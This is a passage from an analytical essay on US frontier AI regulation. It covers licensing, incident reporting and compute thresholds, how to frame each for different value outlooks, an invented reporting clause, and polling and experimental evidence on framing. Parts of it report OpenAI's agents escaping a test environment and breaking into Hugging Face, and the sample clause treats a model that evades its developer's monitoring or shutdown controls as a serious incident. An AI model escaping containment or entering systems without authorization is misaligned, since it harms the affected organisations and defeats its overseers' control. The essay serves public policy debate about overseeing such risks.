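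| Individualist | Published rules and a right of appeal are better than secret pressure from officials | Nobody should need the government's permission to build or sell software | Narrow coverage, short deadlines and an expiry date would help, but people who reject permission on principle will still object |
| Communitarian | Everyone shares the risk, so the public should have a say before release | Delay could keep useful medical or security tools from people who need them | A rule change: fast decisions and early access for urgent uses |

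The charge that licensing protects incumbents came up whenever a large AI company asked for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. When OpenAI called for binding rules in September, critics close to the White House made a similar accusation, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning*. President Trump argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

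OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), replied in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". That reassures a small firm only if the bill includes this limit. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the federal framework that OpenAI had proposed in June and finds the protection for start-ups "asserted rather than engineered". The required audits and evaluations would create a financial barrier for a start-up as it reached the frontier. The size of that barrier would depend on the threshold and on who paid, and the proposal specified neither.

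Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. If a statute used those thresholds, an advocate could truthfully tell most founders that it did not apply to them. But a company that grew past the thresholds would face the full cost of complying at once, unless the law phased the duties in or the government paid for the first tests.

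Exempting smaller companies satisfies an individualist but could give a communitarian a good reason to object. Under Anthropic's limits, a laboratory that spent $900 million on research and had no revenue could train a very dangerous model without falling under the rules.

The FRONTIER Act shows how the word "licence" can mislead. According to WLRN, a Commerce Department official would license the organisations that assess AI companies, though the commerce secretary could also restrict a company's development work if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would need these assessors continuously, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The newsletter still warns that a shortage of assessors could have the effect of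 a ban.

Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. That would ease the shortage, but individualists might prefer a private assessor to a government one.

Deadlines involve a similar choice. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if government evaluators did not finish on time. This protects companies from endless delay, but more models could be released without a finished evaluation when evaluators are busiest. Khan instead suggests a limited extension, which would keep a final date without allowing release every time evaluators miss the first deadline.

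Another argument for licensing is based on corporate law. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that governments grant shareholders limited liability on the assumption that companies can compensate the people they harm. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so the government has to act beforehand. The essay appeared on a progressive site, but individualists who think people should pay for the damage they cause might also find it persuasive.

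### Drug approval and aircraft certification

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that AI models which might create security weaknesses should be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Comparing AI vetting to drug approval may reassure people who trust expert authority, but it gives individualists reason to expect delay and political favours.

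The label "FDA for AI" also misdescribed the plan. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) explains that the leaked draft order was voluntary and gave classified testing to the National Security Agency. The FDA, by contrast, is a civilian regulator that publishes its evaluations, takes public comments on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court. Trump called off the signing at the last moment because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

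The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it as a measure for innovation, cyber defence and American leadership. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks assured conservatives it would not become an "FDA for AI".

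That assurance soon became less convincing. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said the ban was too complex to enforce and shut the models down. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" (Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*). The former White House staffer Dean Ball complains in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

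Londoño considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he thinks the informal system may be worse, because officials in a formal one have to give reasons, follow known criteria and hear appeals. For individualists, the best argument for a licensing statute is probably that if officials are going to control releases anyway, the law should limit how they do it. Senate negotiators discussed one such limit in September, a right for companies to challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

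Even a mandatory system would differ from drug approval. Just Security notes that a drug is a fixed compound with a known formula, while an AI model behaves differently after further training, with different users or when connected to other systems. Cybersecurity is the easiest area to test because examiners can check whether a model exploited a weakness. Comparing the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to drug approval would also overstate what the bill requires, since it sets no pass mark.

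Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison fits Anthropic's proposal, under which the government could block a dangerous release, but not OpenAI's June proposal, under which evaluators could only recommend changes. For both proposals, the comparison implies that the tests are more mature than they are. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI systems are speeding up their own development, whereas aviation engineers have learned from decades of accidents.

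### Incident reporting

Supporters of California's SB 53 described it in several ways. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists transparency, innovation, safety, accountability and responsiveness. It quotes the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on "commonsense guardrails", and three experts on "trust but verify", a phrase many Americans associate with Ronald Reagan and arms control. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), addressed to legislators, emphasizes the state's ability to monitor and respond to incidents. The Economic Security Project, which co-sponsored the bill, spoke of holding developers "accountable to the public interest".

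Each description fits some part of the law, but not always the reporting duty. The claim about innovation rests mainly on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the cluster as a way to "foster democratized AI innovation". A state that copied only the reporting duty could not make the same claim. Opponents of the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. ArcaMax quotes a complaint about the bill's "exhaustive approach".

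At the federal level, Khan finds the broadest agreement on incident reporting of anything in OpenAI's proposal. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan includes "reporting of serious failures", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. By December 2026, mandatory reporting was among the leading ideas in Congress, though legislators had not settled on a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

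| Standpoint | Strongest reason to support incident reporting | Strongest objection | What could answer the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The authorities responsible for public safety learn about failures in time to act | Reports could bring public blame on competent people before anyone knows what happened | Confidential filing and a fair investigation; words are enough if the law already provides them |
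| Egalitarian | Companies can no longer be the only ones who know about their failures | Officials and companies could keep the reports to themselves | A rule change: more publication, and protection for employees who report |
| Individualist | Companies can release models without permission, and people learn if an AI system has damaged their property | Reports could expose trade secrets, and the paperwork could keep growing | Words, if the law guarantees confidentiality and defines incidents narrowly; otherwise a rule change |
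| Communitarian | One company's failure can help prevent another's | The reports could go unread | A rule change: staff, a duty to answer reports and a way to warn others |

The objection about trade secrets is partly a misunderstanding in California and New York, where the state already keeps reports confidential, and advocates there can say so. In a state whose bill has no confidentiality provision, advocates cannot truthfully say this until the sponsors add one.

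Confidentiality gives egalitarians a reason to object, however. Khan suggests that companies file complete versions of their published safety reports with the regulator, and that someone settle disputes over what the public versions leave out. One compromise would adapt this to incident reports. The company could propose cuts to protect technical details, and an independent body could reject any that merely hid an embarrassing fact. This redesign would protect trade secrets and still let the public learn what went wrong.

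The law's definition of an incident partly determines whether anyone reads the reports. Khan compares AI reporting with a 2022 law on cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition of what companies must report four years later. If the definition is too broad, serious cases get lost among trivial ones, and if it is too narrow, companies report almost nothing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a loss-of-control scenario to include a system that behaves "contrary to its instruction". That definition may be useful for designing tests, but a reporting rule based on it could cover trivial errors, such as a chatbot writing two paragraphs when asked for one.

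Companies may also stay silent if a report will be used against them. A law could punish failure to report but promise that officials will not fine a company merely for what it reports on time. Hierarchists and individualists might see this as fair, while egalitarians might see it as an amnesty. Letting victims sue would partly answer that objection. Employees who report failures need separate protection, because a company that wants to hide a failure won't report it even under a lenient law.

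Individualists might also support requiring developers to notify the victims of an incident, since this is a matter of property as much as public safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI proposed that a developer should promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems its model had entered without authorization, as Lehane explains. But a law that requires reports only to a state office does not give victims a right to be notified, however the law is described.

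Advocates sometimes compare AI incident reporting to aviation safety. American aircraft operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them and publishes its findings. NASA separately collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots and others, who receive some protection from penalties. Reports under California's AI law are compulsory, like those to the Board, and confidential, like those to NASA, but the law does not create an independent board to investigate each incident and publish the causes. Comparing the law to aviation safety therefore overstates how much the public would learn from incidents.

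The comparison also fails for open models, whose weights anyone can download. An airline knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, but, as Khan notes, a developer usually cannot see what happens to a model's weights once they are public. California's reporting channel for the public could catch some incidents involving these models, but only if somebody recognizes the incident and knows where to report it.

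### Compute reporting

Compute reporting is harder to present than the other two instruments because it concerns neither a harm nor a decision to release a model. The Biden administration included it in a much wider order in 2023, under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists innovation, competition, leadership, privacy, and protection from discrimination and job disruption among the order's aims.

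| Standpoint | Strongest reason to support compute reporting | Strongest objection | What could answer the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Those responsible for national defence should know who is building the most powerful systems | The records could show foreign spies where to find valuable models and chips | A rule change: secure storage and fewer details |
| Egalitarian | It shows how far a few companies control an important resource | The public may never see the figures, and the companies supply them | A rule change: independent checks and published totals |
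| Individualist | A fixed number leaves officials little discretion and exempts most firms | It could become a system for monitoring private computing | Words can explain today's limits; only the statute can stop officials from extending them |
| Communitarian | Early notice gives public services time to prepare | It could miss a small model that is dangerous to everyone | A rule change: an additional trigger based on risk or capability |

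Individualists' worry has some basis in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require the Department of Energy to outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. Such monitoring would let officials watch a company work, rather than only learn what it reports about a training run. An advocate who wants only notification should say so and support a clause that rules out anything more.

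The objection about small models is also correct, and better wording cannot answer it. Suppose improved methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations this year would take 8 × 10^25 next year, falling below a 10^26 threshold while remaining just as dangerous. Careless advocates make this worse when they describe the threshold as the line between safe and unsafe models.

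Legislators can lower the compute threshold, set a separate one for risky fields, as Biden's order did for biological data, or add a test of the model's capabilities. Each change weakens something individualists like about the rule, because a lower threshold covers more firms and a capability test gives officials more discretion. OpenAI asks for capability-based rules, but these could not replace a requirement that firms give notice before training ends.

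The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. This requirement would keep officials from extending the rule on their own. Given how slowly Congress has acted on AI, it could also leave an outdated definition in force for years.

Compute reporting is partly analogous to the reports that American banks file on cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold can be useful even though a large transaction is not evidence of a crime and smaller ones can still fund crimes. A compute threshold can likewise be useful without measuring danger. But banks report on their customers' money, while AI developers would report on their own computing and so have a stronger motive to undercount. The comparison would also alarm people who already regard bank reports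 as government surveillance.

### Arguments that cross the three instruments

Opponents cite competition with China to oppose almost any AI rule. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Senate Majority Leader John Thune answered in September 2026 that Congress could control the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race. Lehane argued that safeguards help the country lead because people will not adopt technology they distrust.

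Thune's answer is easier to defend for incident and compute reporting than for licensing. Reporting an accident after release does not delay the release, and notifying the government of a training run need not delay the run. Licensing can cause delay, so its supporters need to back their argument with a legal deadline for licensing decisions. The two reporting duties are also easier to present as compatible with freedom to innovate, because neither requires a company to get permission, as licensing does.

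National security can also be an argument for regulation, especially to people who worry about foreign spies stealing a model. But security agencies tend to work in secret, so an official who uses this argument to win over hierarchists may end up with a system that egalitarians cannot inspect. Görgen feared this would happen if intelligence agencies took over AI evaluation.

Child protection is popular with groups that otherwise disagree. The Institute for Family Studies, a family policy group, argues in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* for protecting children from AI and making companies liable for harm. It also asked voters about Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI must serve the human good, and about statements by Hawley and the AI investor Marc Andreessen. According to AP, the White House included child protection in its March 2026 framework for Congress.

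Frontier incident-reporting laws do little for children. California's SB 1119, which OpenAI endorsed in September, is much closer to what a worried parent would expect because it includes age checks, parental controls and audits of companion chatbots. An advocate who uses a story about a child to promote compute reporting is making a case for a law like SB 1119 instead.

Concern about the power of large companies may be the argument that crosses party lines most easily. AP reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said after questioning Nvidia's chief executive that his conduct showed why Congress had to regulate. Hawley's attack on "Big Tech" appeals to a similar distrust. In *As the US Midterms Approach*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) think the AI debate is better understood as populism against established institutions than as humans against machines. They point out that both progressives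 and Trump supporters have opposed local data centres.

This argument fits some instruments better than others. Someone who distrusts both Silicon Valley and Washington may like whistleblower protection and public reports but see a licence as a private deal between the two. Open hearings and published decisions might remove some of that suspicion, but calling licensing "accountability" would not.

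A group called Irreplaceable launched an advertising campaign in December 2026 modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, AP reports, and called for a halt to all frontier AI development. The nuclear comparison conveys urgency, but none of the three instruments is a freeze, because reporting does not stop development by itself and a licensing body can approve it.

### One clause and five explanations

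The following clause is an invented illustration, not the text of any law or bill.

1. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must report any serious incident involving its AI model to the State AI Incident Office within 72 hours of learning of it.
2. A serious incident is one in which the model causes a death or serious injury, enters another organisation's computer system without permission, or evades a control that its developer uses to monitor or stop it. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count unless they affect people or systems outside the test.
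3. The office must keep reports confidential and answer each one in writing within 30 days. Every year it must publish the number and types of incidents, without naming developers.
4. A developer may not punish an employee who reports an incident to the office in good faith.
5. A developer that fails to report an incident is liable to a fine of up to $1 million.
6. This law expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

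An advocate could truthfully explain it in these four ways.

| Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | "A company in charge of powerful technology should answer to a proper authority when something goes badly wrong. It has three days to report, and the state has 30 days to reply." |
| Egalitarian | "Big AI companies should not be the only ones who know when their systems hurt people. They must tell the state, and they can't punish workers who do so. The public will see yearly totals, though not the reports." |
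| Individualist | "This law doesn't make anyone ask permission to release an AI model. Large companies must report serious incidents or risk a fine, but their reports stay confidential, smaller firms are exempt, and the law ends in five years unless legislators renew it." |
| Communitarian | "We all have a stake in AI safety. This law brings reports of serious incidents to one office, which must answer each of them and tell the public every year how many there were." |

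The last sentence of the egalitarian version and the mention of a fine in the individualist version make those versions less attractive, but leaving them out would mislead readers. All four versions could appear on one leaflet without contradicting one another.

A shared explanation could be: "The state needs to hear about accidents to learn from them. If a large company's AI system kills or seriously injures someone, breaks into another organisation's computers or gets round its safety controls, the company must tell the state within three days. The state will keep the report confidential, reply within 30 days and publish yearly totals. Companies that fail to report can be fined. The law doesn't require permission to release a model, and it expires after five years unless legislators renew it."

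This version states a reason first so that people do not have to guess one, as conservatives seemed to do with Voelkel's candidate. People with any of the four outlooks can accept that reason, although some will find it less stirring than a message written for them.

Even a careful advocate might be tempted to promise more than the clause can deliver.

| Promise | Why the clause cannot support it |
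|---|---|
| "This will stop AI disasters." | Companies report after an incident, and the office has no power to halt a model. |
| "You will know which companies had accidents." | The yearly figures do not name developers. |
| "If an AI breaks into your systems, you will hear about it." | The developer has to tell only the state office. |
| "This will make chatbots safe for children." | Harm short of serious injury is usually outside the definition, and smaller developers are exempt. |
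| "Every dangerous AI model is covered." | The duty depends on revenue, and a developer may never learn what others do with an open model. |
| "This will cost companies nothing." | They need staff and systems to detect incidents and report them on time. |
| "Companies will pay dearly if they hide the truth." | The maximum fine for one unreported incident is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the threshold, and less for a larger one. |

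Some of these promises would need only a small amendment. For example, one more sentence could require the developer to notify the owner of any system its model entered, which individualists might welcome. Naming companies would be harder because the individualist explanation promises confidentiality. A power to stop dangerous models would make the clause more like licensing, and the advocate could no longer tell anyone that the state only wants to hear about accidents.

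## Has framing been shown to change views of AI risk and AI rules?

Researchers have shown that reading a short text about AI can immediately change what people say about AI's risks, and can slightly change how much regulation they want. It is much less clear that matching arguments to people's values makes an AI rule more acceptable to them. The most direct attempts at moral reframing on AI failed, and they dealt with using AI in healthcare, not regulating it.

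How much a study can prove depends mainly on whether it assigned messages to people at random. If it did, a clear difference between the groups afterwards almost certainly comes from the message. Most polls ask everyone the same questions, so they don't allow this comparison.

### Conservative arguments for medical AI

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed Americans online and found that conservatives were less comfortable than liberals with AI that diagnoses disease or drives cars, and saw more risk in these uses. The two groups hardly differed over AI for trivial tasks, such as recommending music. The researchers then tried to make conservatives more favourable to medical AI by appealing to conservative values.

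In the first attempt, 400 people read an argument of about 200 words for using AI in healthcare. It appealed either to purity, with the promise of fewer diseased and infected people, or to fairness, with the promise of more equal access to good care. Conservatives' average support for medical AI was 6.76 after the purity argument and 6.51 after the fairness argument, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liberals' averages were 7.07 and 7.90, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. No group read neither argument, so the purity argument may have lowered liberals' support or the fairness argument may have raised it.

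The comparison among conservatives included only 54 people. If half of them read each version, the test was likely to detect a difference only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which would be a very large effect for a single short text.

For the second attempt, Castelo and Ward recruited 200 self-described conservatives and strengthened the conservative text. It now presented technological innovation as the American way and the health of all Americans as a patriotic duty, and it promised less disease. Support averaged 6.23 after this text and 6.26 after one about fairness and care. Trust and perceived risk did not differ between the texts either. The researchers removed people who had rushed, which left 188. Given this result and sample size, a benefit above about 0.3 standard deviations is unlikely, but one as small as the 0.08 average in the climate experiments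 is still possible.

Castelo and Ward suggest that a trusted conservative source might have been more persuasive than university researchers in an online survey. They also point out that many conservatives think companies such as Google and Facebook are hostile to them, so participants may have been reacting more to the companies that make AI than to AI itself.

Either explanation would matter for a campaign, but the failure is weak evidence about framing regulation. Someone who sees AI as dangerous has reason both to refuse an AI diagnosis and to accept a safety rule. The conservative text had to overcome its readers' caution, whereas an argument for incident reporting could appeal to it.

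The researchers published these results partly to put failed tests on the record. Other teams may have tried moral reframing on AI, found no effect and not published, in which case the published studies make the method look more effective than it is.

### Good news, bad news and regulation

Other experimenters have tested arguments about AI itself without matching them to people's values. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used a single hopeful or alarming sentence. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent after the alarming one and 58 per cent after neither. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film robots made no difference.

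In May 2024 another team tested much longer texts on about 3,000 Americans. Some read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length about the harm it would do in those areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The bad-news article lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the good-news article raised them by 0.40. Readers of the bad news also rated federal regulation of AI as more important, by 0.21 points. Readers of the good news rated it no less important than the control group did.

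The researchers' screening could have distorted these figures. They dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article. That group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the other two. The researchers may have planned the unequal sizes, or the screening may have removed many impatient people from the article groups but not from the control group.

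Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Their hopeful text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by far more if combined with other policies. The alarming text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text attributed its figures to scientists for half of its readers and to a news article for the other half.

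The two experiments used different scales, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the full length of the scale.

| Message | Belief that AI's effects are good | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's benefits | +7 | No significant change |
| Article on AI's dangers | −13 | +3.5 |
| AI helps the environment | +10 | −2 (not significant) |
| AI harms the environment | −15 | +3 |

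In both experiments, bad news changed beliefs about AI roughly four or five times as much as it changed views on regulation. This fits the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues, in which people's expectations of AI were only weakly related to their views on governing it. Support also had less room to rise, at least in the environmental experiment, where the control group's average was already 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

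The environmental result on regulation is weaker than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the change, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in that direction. By that test, the probability of a rise this large occurring by chance was 2.7 per cent. The more common two-sided test would double it to 5.4 per cent, just over the conventional 5 per cent limit.

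Neither experiment suggests that hearing about AI's benefits turns people against regulation, so an advocate can probably admit that AI is useful without losing much support for rules. The alarming article increased support for regulation only slightly. It also lowered people's trust in science to solve problems, which might later cause trouble for a regulator that relies on scientific tests, so it would be rash to conclude that fear is the better tool.

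Opinions changed most on a policy that closely matched the text. The hopeful text about buildings raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points on the 200-point scale, more than three times its effect on views of regulation. If the same holds for safety rules, advocates of incident reporting would do better to explain what reports would achieve, since a general warning about AI may change people's mood without changing their view of the rule.

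It hardly mattered whether the figures came from scientists or journalists. This is consistent with the vaccination experiment by Kahan and his colleagues, in which the speaker mattered a great deal, because those speakers had recognisable cultural values. A scientist and a journalist quoting the same figures don't clearly belong to opposing camps.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. As with medical AI, the aim was to make people view the technology more favourably.

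The reported results of the two article experiments are averages across all participants. Egalitarians and individualists could have changed their views by similar amounts, as Coppock would expect, or one group could have changed a lot and the other hardly at all. Brodeur and colleagues asked participants about their age, income, state and trust in scientists, but not about their party or values, so nobody can use their data to tell which happened. Both teams also measured opinions immediately after participants finished reading.

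### When pollsters change the question

Polling evidence looks more encouraging because the numbers are large. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June and presents eight questions as different framings of federal oversight. The institute calls its research independent, but the report argues for binding rules.

| Question | Chose or supported oversight | Chose the alternative or opposed |
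|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
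| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The institute concludes that support holds when the wording changes, but its questions mostly describe different policies. A person could want mandatory standards and still prefer that companies, not officials, write them. The range from 59 to 78 per cent therefore reflects both the wording and people's opinions about what the government should do. The institute did test wording properly in some questions, by giving different versions to randomly chosen parts of the sample, but the report does not separate those results from the rest.

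The 78 per cent is also partly due to a weak alternative. One option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of control, while the "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few opponents of licensing would describe their position that way. When the alternative was voluntary review or company-led standards, which many of them favour, it won 22 or 24 per cent.

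Two of the questions come close to testing the comparison with drug approval. Sixty-eight per cent preferred a formal review "like new drugs" to a light touch, and 65 per cent supported a formal review when the question offered no alternative. The comparison evidently did not put many people off, but it may not have attracted any either, since the difference is within the margin of error and the two questions had different formats.

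Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to export controls (72 per cent against 61), national-security testing (65 against 56) and cybersecurity requirements (71 against 65). Democrats were more favourable to government-led standards (67 against 61) and to coordination with allies (55 against 49). Export controls and safety standards are different policies, so these results don't show that the word "security" persuades Republicans. Republicans may like export controls because these controls target foreign rivals.

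The sample, which included about 340 Republicans, is also too small to settle the matter. If there were about as many Democrats, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is roughly ten points, and only the gap on export controls clearly exceeds it. For the same reason, the institute cannot show that party differences are "negligible", as it claims. The best evidence for a real pattern is that the gap ran in the same direction on all three security measures.

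The clearest comparison in the poll was about local data centres. When respondents chose between banning a data centre and allowing it with no AI rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, 38 per cent chose the ban, though the ban's wording had not changed. Stated support for a policy depends heavily on what people think will happen without it. Licensing, for example, will probably get more support in a poll that compares it with doing nothing than in one that compares it with incident reporting, and legislators are more likely to face the second choice.

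### Adding the other side's argument

A University of Maryland survey gave respondents arguments for and against a proposal before asking what they thought, whereas most advocates test their message without the opposing arguments that voters will hear. One proposal would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. The opposing argument was that this would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy. A majority found that argument convincing, but 74 per cent still supported the requirement, including 77 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats.

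This is encouraging for compute reporting, which also requires companies to give officials information about training. It suggests that people can accept that an objection has some merit without changing their position. But the question was about companies that had to provide information only when asked, and about systems that make decisions about people. Support for routine reports on computing power could be lower.

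Change Research, a polling firm, used competition with China as the argument against stricter AI rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters polled in April preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but more Republicans favoured it than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025.

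In the Politico poll of September 2026, by contrast, voters split over whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk of disaster. One difference is that Change Research asked about "stricter rules" while Politico asked about slowing down. People may support strict rules as long as they aren't told that development will take longer. Neither poll shows how much the China argument reduces support for a rule, because neither had a comparison group that heard the same question without it.

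### Tests by groups that want to win

Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, testing statements by well-known people without saying who had made them. They work for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV: people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
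| Senator Josh Hawley: AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's adviser: America must cut red tape and help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an AI investor: developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Removing the names was a sensible way to find out what people thought of the words. But a real campaign would include the names, and a Democrat who agrees with Hawley's statement may not agree with it when his name is attached. The statements also make different claims. It is hard to object to moral discernment, and someone can agree with the Pope's statement without wanting any law.

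Hawley's populist statement came second but fell short of a majority. Distrust of powerful companies may cross party lines, as earlier evidence suggested, but not be strong enough to win majority support for such heated language. In Britain, *UK Compass* reports that reining in billionaires' power over technology was the only frame for AI regulation that bridged the divide between voters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. That result makes the frame worth testing properly, but the best of several frames in a single test usually looks more effective than it is, because luck partly determines which one comes first.

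Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment in which each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress with one position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Voters on both sides favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Opinions on blocking state AI laws varied more. Republicans in the most Republican states disliked Republican candidates who supported blocking these laws, but Republicans in the most Democratic states liked such candidates.

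The researchers assigned parties and positions at random, so this is much better evidence than the quotations. But it is evidence about policies rather than framing, because nobody read the same policy in two wordings. Respondents were also predicting their own votes, and the researchers advise taking those predictions "with a grain of salt".

Toscano and Stone mention, as a sign that the questionnaire was fair, that several respondents complained it was biased in favour of AI. This is weak evidence, since people who hate AI would probably say the same of a neutral survey.

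The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how advocates can communicate, tested explanations, metaphors, issues and values on a larger scale. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 8,255 people took part in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. The aim, according to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), is to build public understanding of how AI can reduce bias and help marginalised communities. Egalitarians in particular would share these goals, so advice built on them may not suit someone trying to interest individualists in compute reporting. The work also ended in August 2024, before any American frontier AI laws existed.

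### A real incident instead of a warning

Focus groups can suggest why a message works, which polls seldom do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence.

The July script argued that AI might cause a catastrophe, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

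There is good reason to think that an actual event persuades people better than a prediction, especially one made by someone who sells the product. But the August script also differed in other ways. It included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a claim that AI makes people stupid was replaced with one that it dehumanises them. The August participants were also different people, and the break-in was in the news at the time. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the name of a sponsor, and is open about looking for the message that best promotes safety rules. By the firm's own account, the opposing script, which promised miracles in health and food production, was poor.

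Conservatives in both rounds distrusted bureaucracy, so they were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation". These measures included testing by the Department of Energy, a duty to report incidents and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. Anyone presenting incident reporting may therefore do better to explain who has to report what before using the word "regulation". Wording may not be the only reason for the difference, because a sceptic can also see from a specific measure how far the government's power will go.

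Some liberals were distrustful too, worrying that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaign that promised competent enforcement only to conservative audiences would not address these liberals' concerns.

In July, participants supported all the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that is typical, advocates do not have to convince people of the worst dangers before asking them to support a reporting rule. Frightening evidence may still help, for example, to make the issue a priority or to defend a costly rule when companies complain.

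### Before and after a lecture

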